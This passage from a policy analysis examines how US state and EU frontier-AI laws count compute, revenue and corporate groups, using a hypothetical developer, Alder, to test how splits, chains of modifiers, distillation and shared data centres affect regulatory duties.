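New York and Illinois also require some of the information needed to identify a group. If a large frontier developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, its disclosure statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of the developer or did so in the previous five years. For publicly traded companies, the threshold is 50 percent. The developer must file again whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred, as it would be if Alder moved its model from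 one subsidiary to another. However, the statement mostly covers the developer and its owners. It doesn't have to list the companies the developer owns or its sister companies, although both agencies may ask for more information.

All three laws count the whole group to decide which developers are large, but they generally place the resulting duties on the frontier developer alone. Suppose Alder's parent company employs the security staff and runs the network on which a subsidiary trains the model. The subsidiary must publish a framework describing how it protects the model, but the parent doesn't have to publish one because it has trained nothing. If the parent cuts the security budget, the state can act against the subsidiary for breaking its framework but may struggle to act against the managers who made the decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning supports applying the duties to the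 parent as well, at least where it supplies the security or decides how the group uses the model. In New York and Illinois, the state could argue that the parent and subsidiary trained the model in concert.

### Alder's two subsidiaries and Alder's sale

Split (a) divides Alder into two subsidiaries. The one that trains the model is a frontier developer, and the other is its affiliate because the same parent controls both. Their combined revenue keeps the first subsidiary in the upper tier in all three states. It has to write one framework, as Alder did before the split. The second subsidiary doesn't have to write one because it has trained no model.

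The research threshold would give the same result if it included affiliates, because the two subsidiaries together still spend $1.4 billion.

Split (c), the sale to unrelated owners, has a different result because the two firms are no longer affiliates and the state cannot add their revenue together. Neither firm's new model makes it a frontier developer anyway, because each model used only 0.8 × 10^26 operations. If each firm spends $700 million on research, both also fall below the $1 billion threshold, even in a version that counts affiliates' spending.

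Supporters of counting the group should accept this consequence. The two firms now have separate managers and security, and neither can order the other to share a model. If they secretly kept a joint training plan, they might still count as one "person" under the New York and Illinois definitions. Otherwise, the reasons for treating them as one business no longer apply.

A sale may take longer to change the original company's legal status if that company survives as one of the halves. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, so the company that trained Alder's old model would probably remain one, even if its next model were smaller. Illinois refers to a person who "trains" a frontier model, so the company would have a somewhat better argument there that it is no longer a frontier developer. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar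 year, so after a sale in July 2027, the original company could still count as large for the rest of that year because of its 2026 revenue.

The result also depends on who buys the halves. If a retailer with $30 billion in revenue bought one, it would become an affiliate and its revenue would count. The purchased firm would enter the upper tier as soon as it began training a model above 10^26 operations, even if its own revenue were still $400 million.

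### A small laboratory with a large parent

One objection is that counting the whole group can impose different duties on developers of equally dangerous models. Suppose the retailer owns a laboratory with revenue of only $20 million, and the laboratory trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory counts as a large frontier developer because of its parent's grocery sales, which add nothing to the risk. An independent laboratory with the same revenue and model would have to produce a shorter transparency report and no safety framework. The heavier duties might also discourage large companies from buying or founding laboratories.

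California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to its bill's findings. This laboratory is not small in every sense, and it is not obviously behind the frontier. At Heim and Koessler's prices, its training run alone cost about $77 million, nearly four times its yearly revenue, and presumably the parent paid. A business with that much financing can also fund a safety framework. If the law ignored the parent's revenue, any large company could avoid the upper tier by doing its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue.

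This reply justifies asking the retailer's laboratory for more, but it doesn't explain why the independent one should do less. The legislature apparently wanted to spare small companies the cost, since it also warned in its findings that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further laws. Revenue is a reasonable measure of which companies can afford to comply but a poor measure of how dangerous their models are, whether the law counts the revenue of one company or the whole group.

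Counting the group's AI research spending would avoid part of the problem, because the test would ignore the retailer's sales and include research in every part of its business. It would also cover an independent laboratory with little revenue that spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money, which falls outside the upper tier of the state laws. But the change would create a different gap. If the group did no other AI research, a retailer's laboratory that spent $150 million a year would owe nothing under a $1 billion threshold, even though it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. To cover that laboratory, the legislature would also need a threshold for the model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan allow as a possible intermediate step.

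## The case for counting the model, whoever trains it

Alder's model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train, whether one company performed them or two did. If legal duties depended only on that number, a regulator wouldn't need to know which companies belong to one group, and Alder couldn't change its duties by moving staff or revenue between subsidiaries.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the state's policy report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) favour counting the model. They argue that the special problems of foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, come from the models, "not their creators (who vary considerably) or their users". For now, they prefer compute thresholds combined with other measures to thresholds based on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan reached nearly the opposite conclusion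 because they were thinking of risks from a developer's security, staff and internal habits.

Company boundaries stop mattering only if the law counts all the training behind a model, including training by an earlier firm, and makes someone responsible for the result. Laws in the European Union, California and New York do each only partly.

### What a developer loses by using less compute

As Heim and Koessler argue, a compute threshold is hard to evade because, with the same model design and training algorithm, less compute gives a weaker model. They say a threshold based on a benchmark, a standard test of what a model can do, would be easier to avoid, because a developer might lower its model's score on that one test without making the model much less capable.

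Alder would have to cut its training compute by 37.5 percent to stay at 10^26 operations. It would then escape the American thresholds, but its model would be weaker and presumably less dangerous, which is part of what the legislature wanted. Creating two subsidiaries instead would not weaken the model.

Better algorithms complicate the argument because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress, not active evasion. The distinction does little to help a regulator, since a capable model below the threshold is just as dangerous whatever its developer intended. But it matters for splitting, because an undivided company benefits from a better algorithm as much as a divided one does. Algorithmic progress therefore gives no developer a reason to split.

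Work done after pre-training is a bigger problem for the argument. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, took far less compute than pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, they knew of no case where it took more than about 14 percent as much. A developer that stopped pre-training just below the threshold could therefore use little extra compute to recover much of the capability it gave up. It would still be at a disadvantage, because a rival could make the same improvements to a larger model, but some developers might accept that.

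Heim and Koessler give two more reasons for not counting fine-tuning. Scaling laws describe pre-training, and measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version would burden many downstream firms. Under their rule, Alder couldn't lower its count by giving the fine-tuning to a sister company, because fine-tuning wouldn't count. But it would have a reason to describe the last part of its main training run as fine-tuning.

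### How the European Union counts

The EU also counts later stages of training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission will apply the AI Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, and all later development by or for the provider as part of the same model, before and after release. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Alder therefore can't present two stages of training as two models, or avoid counting the first stage by hiring a contractor to do it.

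Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer starts from the weights (the trained parameters) of an existing model, or merges the weights of several models, the compute used to produce those weights also counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments that only taught the staff something does not count. Providers can choose their own estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent.

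A model whose total exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the classification by citing its safety measures, because the Commission regards these as ways to manage a risk that still exists.

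Different rules apply when an independent firm, called a downstream modifier, changes somebody else's model. The firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. It chose a relative test because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

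Some modifiers don't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. For them, the Commission substitutes fixed values:

- If the original has systemic risk, the test is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Otherwise, the test is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These values can be much stricter than the ordinary test. A firm that modifies a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can normally add 3 × 10^24 before it becomes a provider. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it can add only about one ninetieth as much. So a modifier has good reason to ask for the figure, and an original developer that keeps it secret may burden its customers.

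The guidelines divide the duties as follows:

| Who adds the training | Duties of the original provider | Duties of the firm adding training |
|---|---|---|
| A firm acting for the original provider | All duties for the model, with both firms' compute counted | None as a provider |
| An independent firm, adding one third or less | Duties for its own model | Normally none as a provider |
| An independent firm, adding more than one third to a model without systemic risk | Duties for its own model | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary, limited to the modification |
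| An independent firm, adding more than one third to a model with systemic risk | Systemic-risk duties for its own model | Notification and systemic-risk duties for the modified model |

The table leaves out the case where an independent firm's modification takes a model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the firm adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The addition is more than one third of the original compute, so the firm becomes a provider, and the total is 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission's paragraphs on systemic-risk duties for modifiers discuss only originals that already had systemic risk. But the general presumption covers any model with a total above 10^25, including the compute used to train inherited weights. The firm would therefore probably owe the systemic-risk duties too.

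### A small addition that crosses the threshold

The result is different if the second firm adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the same model. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is still above the threshold, but the addition is only 22 percent of the original compute.

The first firm owes the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model. Its model stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP because later training by an independent firm doesn't count toward that model's total. The second firm would normally not become a provider. Neither firm owes the systemic-risk duties, although a single firm that did both stages would.

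If the second firm couldn't find out or estimate the original compute, the fallback value would apply. The compute the firm added is about 60 times that value, so it would become a provider. It would have at least the ordinary duties for its modification, but it would have almost no way to know whether the total compute had reached 10^25.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft dealt with this case more directly by linking a modifier's systemic-risk duties to whether the combined compute exceeded 10^25, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final rules for modifiers contain no such clause.

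The gap is narrow for a single modification. An addition of at most one third can lift a model above 10^25 FLOP only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24, and the total can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25. The Commission could also close the gap in a particular case, either by finding a smaller change significant, since the one-third test is only an indication, or by designating the model on the basis of its capabilities. After a designation, it would still have to decide which firm was the provider.

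### Four small additions in a row

Several modifications can make the gap much larger. Suppose that four independent firms receive the model in turn, and each adds 30 percent to the compute already behind it. The final total is 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 2.86 times the original. Starting from 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the figures are:

| Firm | Adds (10^24 FLOP) | New total (10^24 FLOP) | Addition as share of model received | Addition as share of first model |
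|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 9.00 | 9.00 | – | – |
| Modifier 1 | 2.70 | 11.70 | 30% | 30% |
| Modifier 2 | 3.51 | 15.21 | 30% | 39% |
| Modifier 3 | 4.56 | 19.77 | 30% | 51% |
| Modifier 4 | 5.93 | 25.70 | 30% | 66% |

Whether anyone owes systemic-risk duties depends on what "the original model" means for the later firms, and the guidelines don't discuss successive modifications. If it means the model each firm received, every addition is below one third, so none of the four modifiers becomes a provider, even though the final model's total compute is more than two and a half times the threshold. If it means the first model in the chain, the additions by modifiers 2, 3 and 4 are all above one third, so those firms become providers, presumably with systemic-risk duties because the total is above 10^25.

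Measuring from the first model seems closer to the Commission's purpose, which is to identify when a model has changed significantly. But it wouldn't solve the problem, because four firms could each add 30 percent of the first model's compute and bring the total to 2.2 times the original without any of them exceeding one third.

The Commission reasons that an original provider can't foresee how a modification above the one-third mark will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee, and should allow for, the effects of smaller ones. That is plausible for a single small modification, but less so for the fourth in a row, made by a firm the original provider may never have heard of.

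A chain like this would be hard to arrange. If the first model had used exactly 10^25 FLOP and each firm measured its addition against the model it received, it would take eleven independent firms to reach Alder's 1.6 × 10^26, and each would have to give the next a valuable model. Eleven subsidiaries with the same managers couldn't split the work this way as easily, because they would probably be acting on one another's behalf, and the Commission would then count everything as one provider's work. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the weights is an important factor.

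The EU threshold therefore covers Alder's split (b), in which two sister companies each do half of the training, because even the half-trained model is far above 10^25. If one sister works for the other, there is a single provider. If they were somehow independent and the first had already placed its half-trained model on the EU market, both would be providers of models with systemic risk, and the split would have increased the total duties.

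### Alder's two sisters in California and New York

The American threshold is ten times higher, and split (b) puts each sister company below it. California and New York use the same two clauses, one defining the model and the other its developer.

In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the count for a frontier model includes the original training run and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The finished Alder model probably crosses the threshold under this wording, because its original run and later training each used 0.8 × 10^26 operations and the clause doesn't require the same company to have done both. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) also treats the count as cumulative. But a court could take the words "the developer" to mean that the legislature wanted to add up only one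 developer's work on its own model.

The definition of a frontier developer is a bigger problem for the state's case, because the person who trains the model must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the same threshold. The first sister company began the training but planned to perform only half the operations, and the second finished it but also performed only half. Read literally, the definition covers neither company, so a model above the threshold has no frontier developer. Alder would not have to file even the basic transparency and incident reports.

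The state could reply that the technical specifications in the developer clause include the rule for counting earlier training. On that reading, a company that continues training another company's model has used all the computing behind it. Alder's lawyers would answer that the clause refers to what "the person" has used, and that these words would add nothing if the model's total were enough. But the words may have another purpose. They also cover computing that a person "intends to use", which brings a developer under the law at the start of a planned run, before the model has reached 10^26 operations.

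The state could also argue that one company can use computing that another performs, as a developer does when it rents chips from a cloud provider. If the second sister company directed and paid for the first half of the run, the same reasoning suggests that it used all 1.6 × 10^26 operations. This argument is strong for two sister companies under the same managers but weak for two unrelated firms, so the company boundary still matters.

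The New York State Senate used the same clauses but also counted groups acting in concert as a person, which makes the state's case easier. The second sister company would probably be a frontier developer in New York and might be one in California. Illinois left out the phrase about the person's own use, so the company that completes the model is more likely to count as one there.

The American rules have the same kind of gap as the European one when firms have no common plan. If one firm trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and an unrelated firm adds 0.2 × 10^26, the model probably crosses the threshold, but neither firm has used 10^26 operations itself. If four unrelated firms instead each added 30 percent to the model's running total in turn, the final total would be 2.57 times the threshold, and no firm would have used more than 0.9 × 10^26 operations.

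Lawfare describes why lawmakers might hesitate to close this gap. If California's count is cumulative, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, a family of Chinese models, for customer service. If it isn't, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and offer near-frontier capabilities with few legal duties. The law refers to computing that the person has used, which would probably spare Airbnb because it would have done only a tiny part of the training. But Alder's sister companies could use the same wording as a defence. To treat them differently from Airbnb, a court would have to look at who planned and controlled the whole run.

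The original developer of a model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer after someone else modifies the model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* asks whether the original developer must then update its transparency report, and points out that it may not know about the change or who made it. Under the enacted text, a frontier developer must report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, so the original developer probably doesn't have to report on a version that only someone else deploys.

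*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 separately covered any model that a firm made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. This would have exempted small adaptations, whoever had trained the original model. An independent firm modifying Alder's finished model would have reached the compute limit after adding about 19 percent to its training compute, compared with one third under the EU test. But several firms could still have each added slightly less than 3 × 10^25 operations without reaching the limit, and the rule wouldn't have applied to a half-trained model that was not yet covered.

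California's Department of Technology could recommend a clearer rule in its review of the definitions, which is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A cumulative count does poorly on advance notice and outside verification if the original developer keeps its compute secret.

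### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

Even if a law counted every operation behind a model, developers could still gain capability in ways that add little or nothing to the count.

One way is to train **many small models and use them together**. Alder could train two models with 0.8 × 10^26 operations each and send every task to whichever handles it better. The EU adds up the compute when a developer merges the models' weights, but not when the models remain separate and only pass messages to each other. Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that each model will be weaker than one trained with twice the compute. This reply works well for tasks that need broad ability, because combining two mediocre generalists doesn't produce an excellent one, but less well for tasks that specialists can divide between them, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of an AI agent and a biological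 model.

Developers also use **synthetic data**, which is training data generated by another model. The EU counts the compute used to generate this data unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. This applies whichever company ran the generating model, so Alder couldn't lower its total by giving that work to a sister company. It could lower its total by publishing the data first, because the Commission excludes public synthetic data, which developers may be unable to tell apart from other public data. But competitors could then use the data too, which is probably enough to discourage this. The California and New York clauses mention training and later modifications but not data generation, so they may exclude that compute whichever company uses it.

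Distillation is more troubling. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which makes the small model more capable than its own compute would suggest. The Commission doesn't require providers to count the compute used to train the larger model. A model distilled from Alder's 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP model might need only 5 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training, plus the compute for any private data the larger model generated for it, so it could stay below 10^25 FLOP.

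The guidelines are not entirely clear on this point. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) takes them to mean that smaller variants, including distilled ones, carry the original model's compute. This is convincing for quantization, which stores a model's existing weights less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run. For distillation, the Commission's list of exclusions supports the opposite reading. But the Commission also mentions distillation when it explains why it defines a model broadly, and it treats a provider's later development as part of the same model. A provider's own distilled version might therefore remain under the original model's duties, while an independent firm's version would start a new compute count. If so, the result would depend here too on which company distills the model.

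Somebody still has to train the larger model. In California and New York, that developer is covered as soon as training begins, even if it never sells the model. The EU duties depend on placing a model on the market, which can include internal use that is essential to a service for customers. It is unclear whether using a model only to train its successor would qualify. Arnold and Bernardo suggest treating similar models as one for paperwork, but extending rules against particular risks to distilled models where necessary. That seems sensible, because a second copy of the same report adds little, while a distilled model can spread a dangerous capability to new users.

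**Reasoning at run time** isn't training, so the compute it uses isn't counted. Many models give better answers if they use more compute to work through a problem, so a model trained with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and given a long time to answer may match a larger model that answers immediately. Arnold and Bernardo reply that with equal compute for answering, the model with more training still tends to do better. Training compute can therefore still rank models, even as any fixed threshold becomes a less reliable sign of danger. As with better algorithms, the benefit doesn't depend on how many companies a developer owns.

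A test of the finished model's capabilities could cover all these cases, since the result would not depend on how the model acquired its abilities or how many firms worked on it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that developers may adapt to an indirect measure such as compute until it no longer tracks what lawmakers care about. An earlier version of SB 1047 therefore also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature later replaced that clause with a minimum training cost, which narrowed the bill.

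But a developer can't know a model's capabilities for certain before training it, and may be able to keep the model's test scores low. Like Heim and Koessler, Arnold and Bernardo would use compute as a first filter and then test capabilities, which would help with models above the compute threshold. To catch a distilled model or a chain that falls below the threshold, the law needs a separate route based on capability, such as the Commission's power to designate models.

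### From company boundaries to model boundaries

A threshold that applied only to models would ignore how Alder's two subsidiaries divided their revenue, so split (a) would make no difference. In split (c), neither of the two independent firms would cross the American threshold, which would reflect a real loss of capability. In both cases, the regulator would not have to investigate who owns the companies.

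Chains are different because someone has to carry out each duty. Under a fixed charge per operation, each firm could pay for its own share of the training. A safety evaluation of the finished model is harder to divide, and both the EU and the American laws assign it according to the relationship between the firms. The Commission considers whether one firm acted for another, while the American states consider what a "person" used.

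Lawmakers could reduce this dependence by counting every operation behind a finished model and making the firm that releases it responsible. Alder's second sister would then have to meet the duties for the whole model, whatever its relationship to the first. An unrelated firm that added 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a European model already at 9 × 10^24 would have to do the same. That firm would have spent about $1.4 million on computing at Heim and Koessler's prices, and it might also have to pay for evaluations, incident reporting and stronger security. The European Commission chose its high threshold for modifiers partly to spare such firms, and says it wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive burdens.

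A compromise would add up all modifications since the last version that had a responsible provider. In the chain of four firms, the first modifier's 30 percent would still be exempt, but the second modifier would bring the total to 69 percent and become the provider. The original developer and every later modifier would have to pass along a record of the training done so far.

Such a rule would make it much harder to avoid duties by dividing one model's training among several firms. It would not stop a developer from avoiding them by dividing its work among several models, which it can do without a second company.

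## The case for counting at the data centre, and the problem of shared computing

Alder could set up a second company in a day, but it couldn't move tens of thousands of chips nearly as fast. The chips sit in a building with a large power supply, and they stay connected no matter who owns them on paper. Some researchers and lawmakers have therefore wanted reporting to start with whoever runs the hardware.

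Regulators would also have few such firms to supervise. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten cloud providers could host the training of a leading model. They build on a 2024 proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues, under which cloud firms would keep records for regulators, verify developers' claims and sometimes enforce the rules. A cloud firm already knows how many chips each customer has reserved and for how long, so it knows how much computing took place. It doesn't normally look at the customer's code or data, so it doesn't always know what the computing was for.

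Hardware thresholds usually measure a data centre's speed. A slow data centre can still complete a large training run if it has enough time.

### The cluster threshold in the 2023 order

President Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together, in theory, perform 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). The report had to give the cluster's location and total computing power.

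This definition doesn't mention companies, so if Alder gave half of such a cluster's machines to each of two subsidiaries, the machines would still form one cluster. But the duty fell on whoever possessed a cluster, and each subsidiary would possess only half of one. The reporting clause didn't say what to do in that case. Requiring the operator to report for all the machines would have solved the problem, as long as there was only one operator.

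The threshold was also very high. The European Commission gives a formula that connects hardware to training compute:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved.

In its examples, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip and assumes that training achieves half that speed. On those figures, a cluster at the order's threshold would contain about 100,000 H100s and could complete 10^26 operations in 23 days.

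Suppose that Alder's data centre has a peak speed of 3 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 30,000 H100s. It could train Alder's model of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in about four months, yet it would be far below the cluster threshold. Under the order, Alder would have reported its model but not its hardware. Moving the data centre into a separate company, as in split (d), would have made no difference. The lowest thresholds proposed for international agreements would easily cover a data centre of this size.

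In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, its definition of a computing cluster raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and did not require the connected machines to be in one data centre. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024, preamble). A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven reports with no changes.

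That last requirement would have helped with split (d) at a larger developer. If the developer moved its cluster into a new company, the new company would start reporting and the old one would have to continue for nearly two years. The old company's next report would presumably disclose the transfer, so the regulator could connect the two.

The department had already sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence. The proposed rule was still pending when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, described the rule's fate as uncertain.

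### Making cloud firms identify their customers

Biden's order also covered rented computing, but only when the customer was foreign. American cloud firms would have had to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Provisionally, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's threshold. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information and verify their customers' names, addresses and means of payment. The Commerce Department proposed rules for this in January 2024, but they stalled along with the cluster rule.

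In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional article, Dean Ball asked how a cloud firm could know what a model might be capable of before it was trained. The compute figure in the order partly resolves this problem, because a provider can count operations without predicting capabilities. However, a provider can count only the operations on its own machines.

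The late version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have applied to domestic customers too. It would have required anyone operating a cluster to have written procedures for customers who used enough computing to train a model that the bill covered. Its definition of a cluster kept the order's figures but dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Operators would have had to obtain basic administrative information and assess what the customer intended to do, according to a summary of the July 2024 text by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). They would also have had to be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

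Because these duties depended on having a customer, split (d) could have increased them. A developer that trained on its own large cluster would have had a developer's duties but no customer to identify. If it moved the cluster into a separate company and rented it back, that company would have had to identify the developer. Recombining the companies would have removed this extra duty, so the rule was not merging-proof. The duty would have been light, since a company can easily identify its sister company. The more serious problem is that a regulator relying only on cloud firms' customer records would learn nothing about a developer that owned all its machines.

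### What the law requires in late 2026

The main laws on advanced AI place no duties on compute providers as such. Of the nine American and international frameworks that CSIS compared in June 2026, only SB 1047 covered compute providers. California and New York regulate developers, Illinois adds rules for outside evaluators, and the EU regulates model providers. European legislators never considered extending the AI Act to compute providers. Pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts don't cover them either.

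The federal executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its arrangement for giving the government early access to models is voluntary. Cloud firms must follow export controls, including November's interim rule on restricted chips in overseas data centres. They can hardly comply without knowing who their customers are, but the controls don't give a safety regulator a record of what domestic developers are training.

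A data-centre company may still take on safety work by contract. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk should protect the model and, where appropriate, its physical infrastructure. If Alder rents its machines, it needs the data-centre company to guard the building, but Alder remains responsible under the Act.

Split (d) therefore changes almost nothing under the enacted laws. In Europe, Alder is still the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP. In the American states, it still trained a model above 10^26 operations, because the computing it rented counts as computing it used. The data-centre company has trained no model and owes nothing. Alder also keeps its customers and their $800 million in revenue, so it would remain a large frontier developer even if it sold the data centre to an unrelated owner.

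### Three ways to assign shared computing

Before split (d), Alder owns the machines, uses them and trains the model, so a rule that applies to any of these roles covers Alder. After the split, different companies hold these roles. The division becomes more complicated if the data-centre company takes outside customers and Alder rents extra computing from another provider.

Suppose the data centre runs at half its peak speed for about six months and completes 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Some of them are for Birch, an unrelated developer. Alder also does part of its training at an outside cloud firm. The table shows who would be credited with each job if the law counted by owner, by customer or by model.

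| Job | Operations (10^26) | By owner | By customer | By model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Alder's model in the data centre | 1.2 | Data-centre company | Alder | Alder's model |
| Training the same model at the cloud firm | 0.4 | Cloud firm | Alder | Alder's model |
| Answering Alder's users with an earlier model | 0.6 | Data-centre company | Alder | Not counted |
| Training Birch's model in the data centre | 0.7 | Data-centre company | Birch | Birch's model |

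**Counting by owner** gives 2.5 × 10^26 operations to the data-centre company and 0.4 × 10^26 to the cloud firm. The main advantage of this method is that the data centre's total stays the same after the split. But the total is a poor guide to the danger of any particular model. A data centre serving a hundred small customers could have the same total, and Pistillo and colleagues note that, for widely used models, answering users' requests takes more computing than anything else. Neither owner's total shows that Alder has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

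An owner rule can also count the same machines more than once. Under the 2023 order's wording, three companies might report the same cluster, because one developed it, another acquired it and a third possesses it as a tenant. A regulator that only keeps a register can delete the duplicates, but a levy on each report would charge for the same machines three times.

**Counting by customer** gives Alder 2.2 × 10^26 operations and Birch 0.7 × 10^26. This includes everything Alder rented, if somebody adds the records of both hardware firms. But it also combines unrelated projects, so a customer that trained ten models with 0.2 × 10^26 operations each would have a total of 2 × 10^26, although none of the models was near the American threshold. If a reseller rented machines from the cloud firm and then rented them to Alder, both the reseller and Alder would be customers for the same operations,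 so the law would have to count only the final user.

**Counting by model** gives Alder's model 1.6 × 10^26 operations and Birch's 0.7 × 10^26, wherever the machines are and whoever owns them. It excludes the computing used to answer users. This is the only one of the three totals that matches the purpose of a training threshold. A regulator who adds up the totals for all models may count some operations twice, because two models built on the same earlier model each include its training. This doesn't matter when the law tests each model separately, but it would for a levy on total compute.

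Counting by model is difficult because neither hardware firm can calculate the total. The data-centre company has records of three quarters of Alder's training run, the cloud firm has records of the rest, and only Alder knows that the two parts belong to one model.

A law could therefore require the developer to report the model's total and use the hardware firms' records as a check. Multiplying the number of chips Alder reserved by their peak speed and the time gives the most operations they could have performed. If the training ran at half of peak speed, those maximums would be 2.4 × 10^26 in the data centre and 0.8 × 10^26 at the cloud firm, or 3.2 × 10^26 together. Alder's claim of 1.6 × 10^26 would be plausible. If it instead claimed 0.9 × 10^26, the chips would have achieved only 28 percent of their peak speed, and the regulator could ask why. Alder might have a good explanation, such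 as long interruptions or other work on the same chips.

After split (d), though, the data-centre company's records wouldn't be an independent check, because Alder's managers would control both companies. The cloud firm's records would be more useful, unless its contract gave it influence over Alder or a reason to protect the developer.

### Consortia and volunteers

Sometimes several organizations pool their computing to train one model. Suppose four laboratories, none of which controls another, each supply 0.4 × 10^26 operations on their own machines. An owner rule produces four separate totals of 0.4 × 10^26. A customer rule may produce none, because nobody has rented anything. A model rule gives the correct total of 1.6 × 10^26, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the model.

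The European Commission says that if different people or organizations develop a model for a consortium, and the consortium places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. If the coordinator is the provider, it would owe the duties for the whole model, even if it had supplied none of the computing.

Starting with the coordinator is sensible because it is likely to know the training plan and may be able to stop a release. This works less well if the coordinator is a small office with no budget for safety evaluations. Making the consortium responsible also covers the larger members, but they may then disagree about who does the work and who pays a fine. The consortium probably doesn't need to be a registered company, since the AI Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body" that develops a model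 and places it on the market.

In New York and Illinois, the four laboratories could together be one frontier developer, because those states' laws define a person to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert. It is less clear whether they would be a large frontier developer. If each had revenue of $200 million, their combined revenue would be $800 million. But they aren't affiliates of one another, so that total would count only if the law treated the members' revenue as the group's own. California's law doesn't define a person, so the state's best candidate for a frontier developer might be a coordinator that directed the training and so used all four laboratories' computing.

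The same problem is more extreme with volunteers. Ball mentions Folding@home, a project in which millions of people lent their devices' spare computing power to protein simulations. He thinks AI training is unlikely to become that widely distributed. If it did, and 100,000 volunteers contributed equally to a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, each would have performed 2 × 10^20 FLOP. It would make little sense to call each volunteer a developer, because they would have supplied machines, much as a cloud firm does, without choosing the training data or deciding when to release the model. The person or group that organized the project and released the model would be much closer to the Commission's coordinator.

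Such a project would probably release its model openly, and the AI Act has lighter rules for open models. The developer doesn't have to produce the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU if the licence is free and open-source, nobody pays for access, and the model's parameters and certain other details are public. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. But the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so the project's organizer would have the full set of duties, including protecting the physical infrastructure, which would be particularly hard if it consisted of computers in 100,000 homes.

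### Training spread across sites

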